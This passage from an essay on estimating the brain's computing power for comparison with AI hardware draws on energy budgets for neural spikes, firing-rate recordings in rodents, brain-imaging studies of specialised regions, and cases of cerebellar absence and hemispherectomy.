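Computer chips offer a parallel. For several decades, as transistors shrank, their power use fell in proportion, so a chip of a given size could run all its transistors without overheating. In the mid-2000s, power use stopped falling as fast as size. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer run them all at full speed at once. Engineers call the part that must stay off at any moment "dark silicon".

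Designers can fill the dark area with specialised units, such as one that decodes video and another that encrypts data. A specialised unit can do its job with much less energy than a general-purpose processor. Suppose a chip can use 2 watts, and a general-purpose processor needs all of it to do any one of 20 jobs. If a specialised unit can do one of those jobs equally fast on 0.2 watts, the designer can build 20 such units and switch on whichever is needed. The chip can run only ten units at once, so at least half are always off, and 19 are off when it does one job at a time. It still does each job with a tenth of the power. If space were scarce and power plentiful, the designer would do better to build a general-purpose processor.

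The brain also has to run on little power, so for the same reason it would benefit from having many specialised circuits and using only a few at a time. A twentieth of such a brain could not replace the whole, even if 95 per cent of it were idle at any given moment, because the idle circuits are specialised for other tasks.

Brains are only loosely comparable to chips in this respect. A chip can cut off almost all power to an unused unit, whereas a quiet neuron keeps using energy to maintain its resting voltage. Idle neurons also take up space, and Carlsmith lists volume alongside energy among the constraints that evolution faced. Idle circuits are probably a greater burden on a brain than on a chip, which makes it harder to know how many would be worth having.

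Dark silicon is also a reason not to add up the output of every unit at full speed. In the example, that sum would be 20 jobs at once, twice what the chip's power supply allows. An estimate that assumes every neuron fires fast at the same time overstates the brain's capacity in the same way.

An engineer building an AI system may not need separate hardware for each circuit. Carlsmith notes that evolution had to work with slow, unreliable components and could not redesign the brain from scratch. A computer has faster components and a larger power supply, so it could store the weights of many circuits in memory and use one processor to run whichever circuit the task needs.

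### Rated capacity and actual use

Engineers rate a processor by the arithmetic it can do, regardless of how much a program uses. A graphics chip rated at 1e14 FLOP/s keeps that rating when it is switched off or when most of its multiplications are by zero. On this argument, anyone who lowers their estimate of the brain's computing power because most of its neurons are quiet should also lower the chip's rating in these cases.

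The complaint is fair when someone compares the brain's actual activity with a chip's maximum. If the brain's work takes 1e14 FLOP/s and a program can use only 30 per cent of a chip's rated speed, the chip would need a rating of about 3.3e14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out this difference by assuming that a computer can make full use of its FLOP/s.

The brain's rating need not assume that every neuron is busy. The V100's rating of 1e14 FLOP/s is the arithmetic it can deliver, a tiny fraction of the figure Carlsmith got by having every transistor work on every tick. The equivalent rating for a brain would be the most activity it could sustain. According to Lennie's energy estimates, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would already take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that rate gives 1.8e14 to 1.8e15 synaptic events per second. For any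 given number of synapses, this is 1.8 to 18 times what Carlsmith gets with 0.1 to 1 Hz. A rate of 100 Hz would give 1e16 to 1e17, which the brain could not sustain.

The convention also suits general-purpose hardware better than specialised hardware. A chip's rating is useful because a programmer can apply all of that capacity to any calculation. If brain circuits are specialised, a person doing long division can't use the synapses of a circuit that recognises faces. The more specialised the circuits are, the less we can infer from a whole-brain total about the computing power available for any one task.

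### Billions of neurons and ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) ask why the brain needs billions of neurons for behaviour that conveys only about 10 bits per second.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" gives the example of an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. People take in information at a similar rate. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion who inspected one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second. Most of the paper's other examples fall between 5 and 50 bits per second.

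The roughly 6 million cones (light-detecting cells) in each eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times as much as the typist's fingers. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second at about 2 bits per spike, can transmit about 10 bits per second.

A calculation can be hard even when its input and output are short, so these figures don't show that the brain performs little computation. Carlsmith gives the example of RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long that is the product of two primes. Finding those primes took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core, though researchers split the work across many machines.

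The figure of 10 bits per second also leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included them, though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, was also persuaded, and told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought. Sauerbrei's objection matters for computing power because people can walk and talk at the same time, so a machine that matched them would need enough speed for both sets of circuits together.

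Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, close to the senses and muscles, from an "inner" brain that makes decisions. The outer brain has an obvious use for many neurons because it does many things in parallel. The primary visual cortex, for example, has about 10,000 modules of roughly 100,000 neurons each, and each module analyses a small patch of the visual field. The modules work simultaneously, so a computer that handled a whole scene in the same way would have to be fast enough to run them all.

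The number of neurons in the inner brain is harder to explain, because people seem to think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that the brain needs so many neurons because each one is unreliable. A single fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond, and a single neuron deep in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey. They also find little evidence that the brain keeps duplicate neurons. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in one part of the visual field, which duplicates ought to prevent.

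This counts against Bostrom's suggestion that large pools of neurons fire together to overcome noise. It is also a change from what Meister told Carlsmith a few years earlier, that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one neuron can't do so reliably.

The tasks also seem to need few neurons. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces much of how monkeys make simple decisions. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many neurons as a few square millimetres of cortex contain. A fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies.

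The comparison shows how little hardware a narrow task can need, but it doesn't settle how much a person needs, because sorting photographs into 1,000 categories is a small part of what people can do with what they see.

Zheng and Meister suggest that the missing factor may be the variety of tasks people perform. Someone memorising a deck of cards switches every few tenths of a second between recognising a card, storing it and adding it to a story. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a person may perform thousands of different "microtasks" in a day. The billions of neurons in the inner brain might route information to and from each microtask. Or the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for one microtask, an idea they call "very speculative".

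The second suggestion is close to the view that quiet neurons belong to specialised circuits. The prefrontal cortex has about as many neurons as the primary visual cortex, so if its modules were the same size as those in the visual cortex, it would have about 10,000 of them. If a person used one at a time, the other 9,999 would be idle but still necessary. A computer would have to store every module and switch between them quickly, but it would need only enough speed to run one.

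Existing experiments could easily have missed such modules, because they mostly use very simple tasks. A mouse that chooses between the same two images hundreds of times has no reason to use more than a few circuits. Zheng and Meister imagine researchers who study the visual cortex by showing monkeys nothing but a rotating propeller. These researchers would find that two variables describe most of the activity, and would learn almost nothing about what the region does. Summarising thousands of neurons with a handful of variables could otherwise justify lower estimates of the brain's computing power, but so few variables may be enough only because the tasks are simple.

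If the brain has so many modules, it is unclear why a person can't run several trains of thought at once. Limited energy seems an incomplete answer. Nautilus suggests that attention is narrow because no more than 1 per cent of the cortex's neurons can be active at a time, but 1 per cent of its roughly 10 to 20 billion neurons would still be enough for 150 to 300 networks the size of AlexNet, even with every unit active. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to think in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about".

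## How many neurons are active at once

Both sides of the dispute accept that most neurons are quiet at any moment, but the quiet share could be 85 per cent or more than 99. Researchers have tried to estimate it by calculating how many spikes the brain has the energy to produce, and by recording from neurons directly. The energy calculations give a very low figure for the share of human neurons active at once. Recordings from rodents give a higher figure, and most of the difference seems to be real.

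### The cost of a spike

When a neuron fires, sodium ions flow in and potassium ions flow out. Pumping them back uses ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a molecule that cells make from glucose and use as fuel. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates how much ATP one spike uses in the human neocortex and compares that with the amount available to the neocortex.

A spike uses the most energy in the cells that receive it. An average neuron in the human neocortex makes about 17,500 synapses. Lennie assumed that half of them fail to pass on any given spike, so each spike causes about 8,750 small voltage changes in other cells. Reversing these takes 1.2e9 molecules of ATP. Sending the spike through the neuron's own fibres, including about 100 millimetres of axon, takes another 9.2e8, and releasing and recycling the chemical transmitter takes about 2e8. The total is about 2.4e9 molecules,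 3.3 times as much as in a rat. Lennie got these figures by scaling up estimates of energy use in rat neurons, which have shorter fibres and fewer synapses.

He estimated the supply from brain scans, which show that each gram of human cortex uses about 0.4 micromoles of glucose a minute. At 30 molecules of ATP for each molecule of glucose, 475 grams of neocortex gets 3.4e21 molecules of ATP a minute. A drug that stops the ion pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps must use about 1.7e21. They have to run even when no neuron fires, because ions leak through the membrane all the time. Maintaining the resting voltages of neurons and their supporting cells takes 1.3e21, which leaves about 3.9e20 for spikes:

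3.9e20 ATP per minute ÷ 60 seconds ÷ 2.2e9 ATP per spike ÷ 1.9e10 neurons = about 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron

Lennie divides by 2.2e9 here, although he put the total energy use of a spike at 2.4e9. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) treats this as a small error, but the lower number seems right because it leaves out the energy used to release and recycle transmitter, which the calculation does not count as part of the pumps' energy use.

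An average firing rate of 0.16 Hz limits how many neurons can be active at once. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 Hz, as a strong signal. The energy supply could support strong signals in only 1 neuron in 312, or about 60 million across the neocortex, if all the others were silent. At an average of 100 Hz, the rate Bostrom assumed, energy use would be 79 times higher than normal. Even an average of 13 Hz would take more energy than the whole body normally uses.

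Judging by Lennie's supplementary figures, his result seems quite sensitive to the share of energy that the pumps use, although he writes that no single source of error has a large effect. Maintaining resting voltages takes most of the pumps' energy, so a modest change in the pumps' share makes a big difference to what remains for spikes.

| Assumption | Average firing rate |
|---|---|
| Lennie's best estimates | 0.16 Hz |
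| Pumps use 40% of the energy, not 50% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pumps use 60% of the energy | 0.30 Hz |
| Cortex uses 0.6 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, not 0.4 | 0.51 Hz |
| 80% of synaptic transmissions fail, not 50% | 0.24 Hz |
| Half as many neurons | 0.23 Hz |
| Several cost-lowering assumptions together | 0.94 Hz |

At an average firing rate of 0.94 Hz, just under 2 per cent of neurons (about 1 in 53) could fire strongly at once. Lennie's conclusion that the limit may be below 1 per cent is therefore a best estimate, and a limit of 2 per cent is also compatible with his data. A much higher limit would be hard to reach because, as AI Impacts points out, even if signalling took all of the energy, the average rate would rise only about eightfold, to a little over 1 Hz.

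### Why the figure for rats is higher

Lennie's main source for the energy used by a spike was a study of rodents, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001). Attwell and Laughlin concluded that up to 15 per cent of neurons could be active at once, almost 50 times Lennie's figure of 1 in 312.

Lennie's figure is a limit set by the energy supply, whereas Attwell and Laughlin were predicting which kind of code would use energy most efficiently. Sparse coding uses fewer spikes, but a code with very few active neurons needs more neurons in total to represent the same number of things, and each neuron uses energy even at rest. Total energy use is therefore lowest when an intermediate share of neurons is active.

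Lennie reports that a similar model, based on the energy use of human neurons, gives a share of 1 to 4 per cent active at once in a group that has to represent between 100 and 1,000 things. The human cortex does not have enough energy to keep even that share active everywhere. If 3 per cent of the neurons in each busy area fired strongly, less than 10 per cent of the cortex could be busy at once.

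The species also differ, with rat cortex using about three times as much glucose per gram as human cortex. A human neuron takes 2.6 times as much energy as a rat neuron to maintain at rest and 3.3 times as much for each spike. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average firing rate of 4 Hz for rats, 25 times Lennie's estimate for people. The difference remains large when Lennie's definition of a strong signal is applied to both species, since 4 Hz would be enough for 8 per cent of a rat's cortical neurons to be strongly active at once.

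Some areas of the human brain can be much more active than the average. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50 per cent when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this increase would support strong signals in 1 neuron in 63, or perhaps 1 in 25 if the neurons already fire at a few hertz in the dark. He thought 1 in 63 more likely. Sensory areas are among the parts of the cortex that use the most energy, so he doubted that a larger share of neurons is ever active at once elsewhere in the cortex.

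### Later energy budgets

Attwell and Laughlin overestimated the energy needed to send a spike along a fibre. Sodium flows into the cell while potassium flows out, and the two currents partly cancel, so more sodium has to enter than the voltage change alone would need. Their estimate of this effect came from the squid giant axon, where four times the minimum amount of sodium enters. In mammalian cortical neurons the excess is only 24 per cent. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) corrected the estimate, reducing the energy attributed to the spikes themselves by 69 per cent.

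Lennie's calculation used the older figure. The same correction lowers his estimate of the energy used per human spike by a little over a quarter, because most of that energy is used at synapses. His estimate of the average firing rate then rises from 0.16 Hz to about 0.22 Hz.

Sources disagree more about how much of the brain's energy goes on signalling. In Lennie's budget, spikes and their effects use about 13 per cent of the neocortex's energy. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) cites a budget in which neuronal signalling uses about 70 per cent of the energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses. If that share applied to the neocortex, Lennie's figures for its total energy use and the energy per spike would imply an average firing rate of about 0.9 Hz. This is close to the top of Carlsmith's range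 of 0.1 to 1 Hz, while Lennie's best estimate is near the bottom, so the energy evidence supports the range without favouring either end.

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimated that computation in the cortex uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication uses 3.5. The whole brain is often said to use 20 watts. These figures measure energy use, not the number of operations, so the small figure for computation doesn't mean that the cortex computes little. Levy and Calvert also estimated that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire, so a silent neuron may already have received most of those it needs for its next spike.

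### Neurons that electrodes miss

Energy budgets give an average, but finding out how spikes are divided among neurons takes recordings. Until about 2010, these were severely biased towards busy cells, because researchers pushed a thin metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up spikes, then stopped and recorded. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, point out that the tip can detect neurons up to about 50 micrometres away, and that hundreds of neurons lie within that range. Researchers would not have needed to search for a fast-firing neuron if such neurons were common.

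Shoham and colleagues based their estimate that over 90 per cent of neurons may be silent on this mismatch. They compared the missing cells to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see directly. But a low count may have other causes. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* lists several that engineers have proposed, including cells that burst when the electrode goes in and torn membranes that coat its surface. An electrode can therefore miss a neuron that fires normally.

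A better method is to press the tip of a fine glass tube against one cell at a time. The researcher can tell that a neuron is there even if it never fires, and can inject a small current to check that it still works. O'Connor and colleagues, whose data Levenstein and Okun reanalyse, used this method in the part of the mouse cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. Neurons that fired less than once in 100 seconds made up only 13 per cent of the sample (14 of 106), far less than 90 per cent.

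Levenstein and Okun used these recordings to estimate how firing rates vary within a small column of the mouse's sensory cortex:

| Firing rate | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 Hz | about 15% |
| 0.01 to 1 Hz | about 25% |
| 1 to 10 Hz | about 35% (the remainder) |
| Above 10 Hz | about 25% |

The quieter half of the neurons produced only 4.1 per cent of the spikes. In visual cortex recordings made with silicon probes, the share was 8.7 per cent. These probes record from many cells at once, and researchers insert them without searching for busy ones. They still miss some of the quietest cells, but far fewer than the old electrodes did. Levenstein and Okun conclude that the dark-matter problem is not real. Firing rates vary enormously, most neurons are at the low end, and the old electrodes could not pick those out.

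Their fitted curve implies a mean of about 7 Hz once the silent cells are included. Howarth and colleagues cite a similar figure of 7.8 Hz for the same part of the cortex while an animal runs through a textured environment, and 3.8 Hz while it sleeps. These rates are more than 20 times Lennie's estimate for people. Part of the difference may be because they come from a busy sensory area, but the human cortex does not have the energy to sustain such rates throughout. An estimate of the human brain's computing power should therefore not use firing rates from mice. Checking the human figure by the same method is difficult, because doctors place electrodes in people's brains mainly to diagnose or treat disease.

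Some neurons tend to stay busier than others. Levenstein and Okun report that a neuron that fires quickly during sleep usually fires quickly when the animal is awake too. Each neuron spends most of its time in a slow, irregular "ground state", and its firing rate in that state largely determines its average rate. Some quiet neurons therefore seem to be slow by nature, which complicates the idea that neurons are quiet because the task they specialise in hasn't come up. But neurons can also switch into faster states for particular purposes. Some cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, do so when the animal reaches a particular place.

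### Silent for now or silent for good

Some regions are much quieter than the whisker cortex. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, made while rats explored an open space or a raised circular track. Of the 190 recordings, 163 (86 per cent) came from silent neurons. A small current readily made these neurons fire, so they were functional.

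*'Silent' neurons in the sensory cortex can be recruited* (Fadelli, 2024) describes an experiment at University College London which suggests that mice can use otherwise silent neurons in the sensory cortex to improve their processing of sensations.

*The dark matter of the brain* (Ovsepian, 2019) goes much further and argues that the great majority of neurons are permanently silent, and that the brain uses a great deal of energy to keep this huge reserve inhibited. If that were true, an estimate of the brain's computing power could ignore most of its neurons. Neuroskeptic doubts the claim in *Silent Neurons*, a blog post about the paper. A recording lasts minutes or hours and covers a few situations, so it can't show that a neuron never fires. The glass-tube recordings are also strong evidence against the claim, at least for the whisker cortex, where about 87 per cent of the cells fired.

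The popular belief that people use only 10 per cent of their brains rests on a similar mistake. Few neurons fire strongly at the same moment, but different neurons fire at different moments. If 1 cortical neuron in 312 fired strongly for 200 milliseconds, then a different 1 in 312, and so on, every neuron would have a turn in about a minute. Real neurons do not share the work so evenly, but the example shows that the brain can use every neuron even if only a tiny share fire strongly at any moment. The brain also uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at roughly 2 per cent of its weight, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), which would be surprising if most of the brain were unused.

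### The cerebellum

Lennie's figures cover only the neocortex, which has about 19 billion of the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, where activity is very different.

The cerebellum's output comes from Purkinje cells, large neurons that fire almost constantly. Howarth and colleagues use a rate of 50 Hz for them in rats, which Lennie counts as a strong signal. A Purkinje cell can therefore be "strongly active" without any particular task, so a high firing rate alone does not show that a circuit is being used for one.

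Granule cells are tiny, and in rats they outnumber Purkinje cells by 274 to 1. Howarth and colleagues assume that granule cells fire at 3 Hz on average, though they say there is no good measurement of the rate. If human granule cells fired at that rate, the cerebellum would produce about 2e11 spikes per second, compared with about 3e9 for the whole neocortex at Lennie's rate. This is possible because granule cells need so little energy. One spike in a human cortical neuron uses as much ATP as a rat granule cell uses for signalling in 18 seconds. A granule cell uses most of its signalling energy to maintain its resting voltage, and doubling the firing rate of all granule cells would raise the signalling energy of the rat's cerebellar cortex by only 17 per cent.

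The brain's energy supply therefore limits firing rates much less in the cerebellum than in the neocortex. This weakens any estimate that applies one rate to the whole brain. The effect on an event count depends on how many of the brain's synapses receive spikes from granule cells.

### Recordings across the whole brain

An average firing rate is a poor guide to how many neurons respond when an animal does something. The largest study of this question comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded from 139 mice, using 699 probe insertions across 279 brain areas. Of the 621,733 units they detected, 75,708 were clearly isolated single neurons, and many of the others mixed the spikes of several neurons.

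All the mice did the same task. A pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

The share of neurons that responded depended heavily on which part of the task the researchers looked at:

- Only 0.5 per cent fired differently according to which side the pattern was on, during the first tenth of a second after it appeared. Even in the visual cortex the share did not exceed about 10 per cent.
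- About 4 per cent fired differently according to which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel.
- In most regions, more than half fired in step with at least one movement of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue.

Activity in nearly all the recorded regions also differed depending on whether the mouse had just received a reward, though much of the difference may reflect the licking that followed.

None of these percentages measures the share of neurons firing at one moment. A neuron that fires vigorously for patterns on both sides is active but doesn't count towards the 0.5 per cent, because its firing does not differ between left and right. Many neurons in the visual cortex may also have been left out because the pattern appeared outside the small part of the scene to which they respond. A neuron can count towards the "more than half" even if movement changes its firing only slightly, and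 such effects were often small. The reward had the largest influence of all the events that Meshulam and colleagues modelled, yet it explained on average less than 1 per cent of the variation in a neuron's firing.

A small minority of neurons carried specific information about the pattern or the choice, while slight changes in activity linked to movement appeared almost everywhere. Meshulam and colleagues caution that not all of this widespread activity helps to produce the movements. These results fit neither a brain in which a few specialised neurons are active while the rest are idle, nor one in which most neurons are heavily involved in the task.

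More recent recordings also found signs of movement in many parts of the brain. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes with a total of 3,072 channels to record from mice performing complicated sequences of licks. They could work out details of the licking from neurons in more than 20 brain regions.

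### Energy use at rest and during a task

The brain's energy use rises only slightly when a person starts a difficult task. Jamadar and colleagues put the increase during goal-directed thinking at about 5 per cent, which is less than one extra watt for a brain that runs on about 17 watts. If hard thinking switched on large numbers of idle neurons, the increase should be much larger.

The change in a particular region can be much larger. During a task, the regions involved in it use more glucose and those that are more active at rest use less. This pattern reverses when the task ends. The rise in the visual cortex that Lennie describes shows how much one area can change while the total stays almost constant.

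This limits how far the brain's peak activity can exceed its average. In Lennie's budget, spikes in the neocortex account for just under 6 per cent of the whole brain's energy. If the extra 5 per cent used during a task all went to these spikes, their average rate would nearly double, from 0.16 Hz to about 0.3 Hz. If signalling instead takes 70 per cent of the neocortex's energy, the same addition would raise the rate by only about 16 per cent. So a computer that reproduced every spike would need at most about twice as much capacity for synaptic events in the neocortex during a task as at rest. But scans of glucose use average over many seconds, so they could miss a much higher peak lasting a fraction of a second.

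Most of the energy the brain uses at rest goes on maintenance and on activity unrelated to the immediate task, such as strengthening memories. A machine that did only the task in front of it might not need some of this activity. But Jamadar and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the background activity also keeps neurons ready to respond, and that a brain with much less of it would be slow to start anything new.

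## How much of the brain one task uses

An AI with a narrower job than a person's could leave out some of what the brain does. How much it could leave out depends on how many circuits the brain's abilities share, because a designer could drop only the circuits that the wanted abilities don't need. Some of the brain's circuits serve mainly one ability, while others are used in nearly every demanding task, so a narrower AI could do without some of them, but the saving in computing power is hard to measure.

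### Circuits for faces and language

Much of the evidence for specialised circuits in people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It tracks blood oxygen, which changes within a few seconds when nearby neurons become more active. Researchers usually scan someone in two conditions that differ in one respect, subtract one signal from the other, and mark the places where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

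In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people while they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch on the underside of the brain responded significantly more to faces. In further tests on smaller groups, the patch also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, which made simpler explanations unlikely.

An fMRI signal averages over many neurons. Lennie's figures (19 billion neurons in 475 grams of neocortex) imply that a cube of cortex three millimetres across holds about a million. A patch could therefore respond to faces because all its neurons do so weakly or because a few do so strongly. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006) investigated this in two macaques in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*. They used fMRI to find the largest face region in each animal and then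 recorded from single neurons inside it. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97 per cent were strongly selective for faces. This is among the clearest examples of a specialised circuit in neuroscience, although the percentage excludes any neurons that responded to none of the pictures.

Language also has its own largely dedicated regions. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located the language regions in each person separately, then measured how those regions responded to arithmetic, working memory, music and tasks that require people to suppress a habitual response. They found little or no response to any of these. Earlier scans had suggested substantial overlap between language and other tasks, but many averaged data from several people. Language regions sit in slightly different places in different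 people, so averaging can blend them with neighbouring regions.

Some of those neighbours are active during many different tasks. In *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013), Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher applied the same person-by-person method to seven difficult tasks, including arithmetic and holding information in memory. The same small areas at the front and top of the brain became more active whichever task a person was doing. An AI without an equivalent of these shared areas would probably be bad at most things that people find hard, whereas one without an equivalent of the face region might only be bad at faces.

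### What a brain scan leaves dark

The colours on a brain scan mark differences in activity between two conditions, so a scan with one "lit" region does not show that the rest of the brain is off. Suppose one region's activity is 100 units when a person looks at houses and 102 when they look at faces, while another region's is 101 both times. The scan shows the first region in bright colour and leaves the second blank, though they are almost equally active. Real differences are often only a few per cent, and any that fall below the statistical threshold are left out of the image.

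Brain scans detect task-related activity in much more of the brain when researchers collect enough data. In *Whole-brain, time-locked activation with simple tasks* (2012), Gonzalez-Castillo, Saad and colleagues scanned three people repeatedly doing a simple visual task. When they averaged about a hundred runs for each person, the signal changed in time with the task in more than 95 per cent of the brain.

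Many of the changes were small, and some may reflect alertness, eye movements or the effort of pressing a button, so they don't show that the task needs 95 per cent of the brain. In the recordings from mice, movement similarly had slight effects almost everywhere, while very few neurons carried specific information about the picture. So we can't determine from a scan what share of the brain a task uses, because the result ranges from a small share to nearly all of it depending on how strict the threshold is.

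A region that is bright on a brain scan may also not be necessary for the task. To test whether it is, researchers need to see what happens when it stops working or is missing. Some children with severe epilepsy have an operation that removes the cortex used for visual recognition on one side of the brain. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* reports that these patients were worse than other people at recognising faces and objects, but not words. The suggested explanation is that word recognition normally settles in the left hemisphere alone, while face and object recognition use both. One hemisphere would then be enough for words but not quite enough for faces. Patients who had lost the left side did worse on visual recognition overall, perhaps because the right side had taken on reading as well as its usual work.

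A smaller study found less impairment. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* compared nine children who had had cortex removed from one side of the brain with nine who had not, and found the patients' visual perception largely normal. But the operations ranged from removing a small area to removing a whole hemisphere, and some took tissue from the front of the brain, where surgery should affect vision less.

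### Cortex that takes on other work

A brain circuit can sometimes do a job other than its usual one. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual cortex, at the back of the head, receives no signals from the eyes, but it becomes active when they read Braille. In *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, Cohen, Celnik and colleagues (1997) tested whether this activity matters by using magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex briefly while people identified letters by touch. The pulses caused blind people to make more mistakes but did not affect sighted people's performance.

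*Alexia for Braille following bilateral occipital stroke in an early blind woman* (Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) supports the same conclusion. It describes a skilled Braille reader who could no longer read Braille after strokes on both sides of her visual cortex, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise intact.

Eric Drexler estimates in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, that the visual cortex makes up about a fifth of the brain. In a physicist who has been blind from birth, the visual cortex has taken on other work. The physicist's success therefore doesn't show that physics needs at most the computing power of the other four-fifths, because we can't tell how well they would manage without the visual cortex.

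Language processing can also shift to another part of the brain. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, which argues for a contested view of the mind, collects several such cases. One is a woman who speaks English and Russian and grew up without a left temporal lobe, which contains important language regions in most people. Tuckute and colleagues (2022) scanned her and found a working language network in her right hemisphere. The front of her left hemisphere, which normally responds to language too, was intact but did not. It did respond to other demanding tasks, so it was not idle.

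These cases make it likely that much of the cortex can learn several kinds of work, at least if it starts early. They are weaker evidence that the cortex has spare capacity. A region may take on a new function because it has lost its old one, as in blindness, or it may then perform its old function less well, as seems to happen when the right hemisphere takes over reading.

### Living without a cerebellum

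People who lack part of the brain provide a more direct test. The cerebellum contains four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and these would look dispensable if the few people who live without a cerebellum could do everything that other people do.

No one has shown that people born without a cerebellum can function normally. *Small but Mighty*, a review of common misunderstandings about the cerebellum, calls the idea that they do a "neuromyth". Some reports describe normal abilities, but every well-studied case showed evidence of impairment. These people learned to walk late, were slow to acquire language and had slurred speech. The reports also describe low intelligence and poor results at school. Other malformations of the cerebellum cause similar problems, and more severe malformations generally have worse effects.

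There are very few cases, and the survivors may not be typical. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a study of one patient, notes that many people with the condition die early and that the data on those who live are few and inconsistent. Most people described as living "without a cerebellum" have small remnants of cerebellar tissue.

How far an estimate could fall also depends on what it counts. If computing power scales with energy use, leaving out the cerebellum would reduce an estimate by less than a tenth. An estimate based on computing whether each neuron fires at every time step would fall much further. With Izhikevich's model and one-millisecond steps, removing 80 per cent of the neurons would lower it from about 1e15 to 2e14 FLOP/s. Most of that reduction would come from granule cells, which may not need such a detailed calculation anyway.

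### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy that starts on one side of the brain. Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues (2004), in *The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children*, followed up patients who had this operation at the Johns Hopkins Hospital between 1968 and 1997. On average, the patients were about seven at surgery and were followed up five years later.

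For 53 of the patients, the researchers had IQ scores (or equivalent developmental scores) from before and after surgery. Scores changed by less than 15 points in 34 patients, fell by 15 or more in 11, and rose by 15 or more in 8. IQ tests compare a child with others of the same age, so a child whose score stays steady over several years has kept learning, and one hemisphere can evidently support a good deal of learning.

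The averages depended mainly on the disease that had caused the seizures:

| Cause of the seizures | Patients tested twice | Average IQ before | Average IQ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen syndrome (progressive inflammation of one hemisphere) | 31 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| Cortical dysplasia (malformed cortex) | 15 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| Stroke or malformed blood vessels | 7 | 72.7 | 78.7 |

These children were already well below the population average of 100 before surgery. Their epilepsy had often disabled the hemisphere that the surgeons removed, and the seizures can also disturb the other one. A steady score shows that losing a badly damaged hemisphere does little further harm, but not that the same is true of a healthy one.

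It might be better to compare scores after surgery with the population average. Children with Rasmussen syndrome, who usually have one fairly healthy hemisphere left, averaged 75.7, about 24 points below the norm. Years of illness, seizures and medication probably account for some of that gap, so it doesn't isolate the second hemisphere's contribution either. The 15-point threshold is also generous, because it is a full standard deviation on an IQ test. A child could fall from 80 to 66 and still count as little changed.

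IQ leaves out much of what these children had lost. Those with Rasmussen syndrome scored particularly low on physical skills such as hopping, cycling and using scissors. Their average picture-naming score also fell after surgery, from 89 to 82 among the 20 tested both times. Of all 71 patients, 37 attended mainstream schools, 23 of them with extra support. Cleveland Clinic's *Seizure freedom is the best single predictor of functional outcome* notes that almost all such patients have weakness on one side and no useful function in that hand even before the operation. A comparison of scores before and after surgery would miss this loss too.

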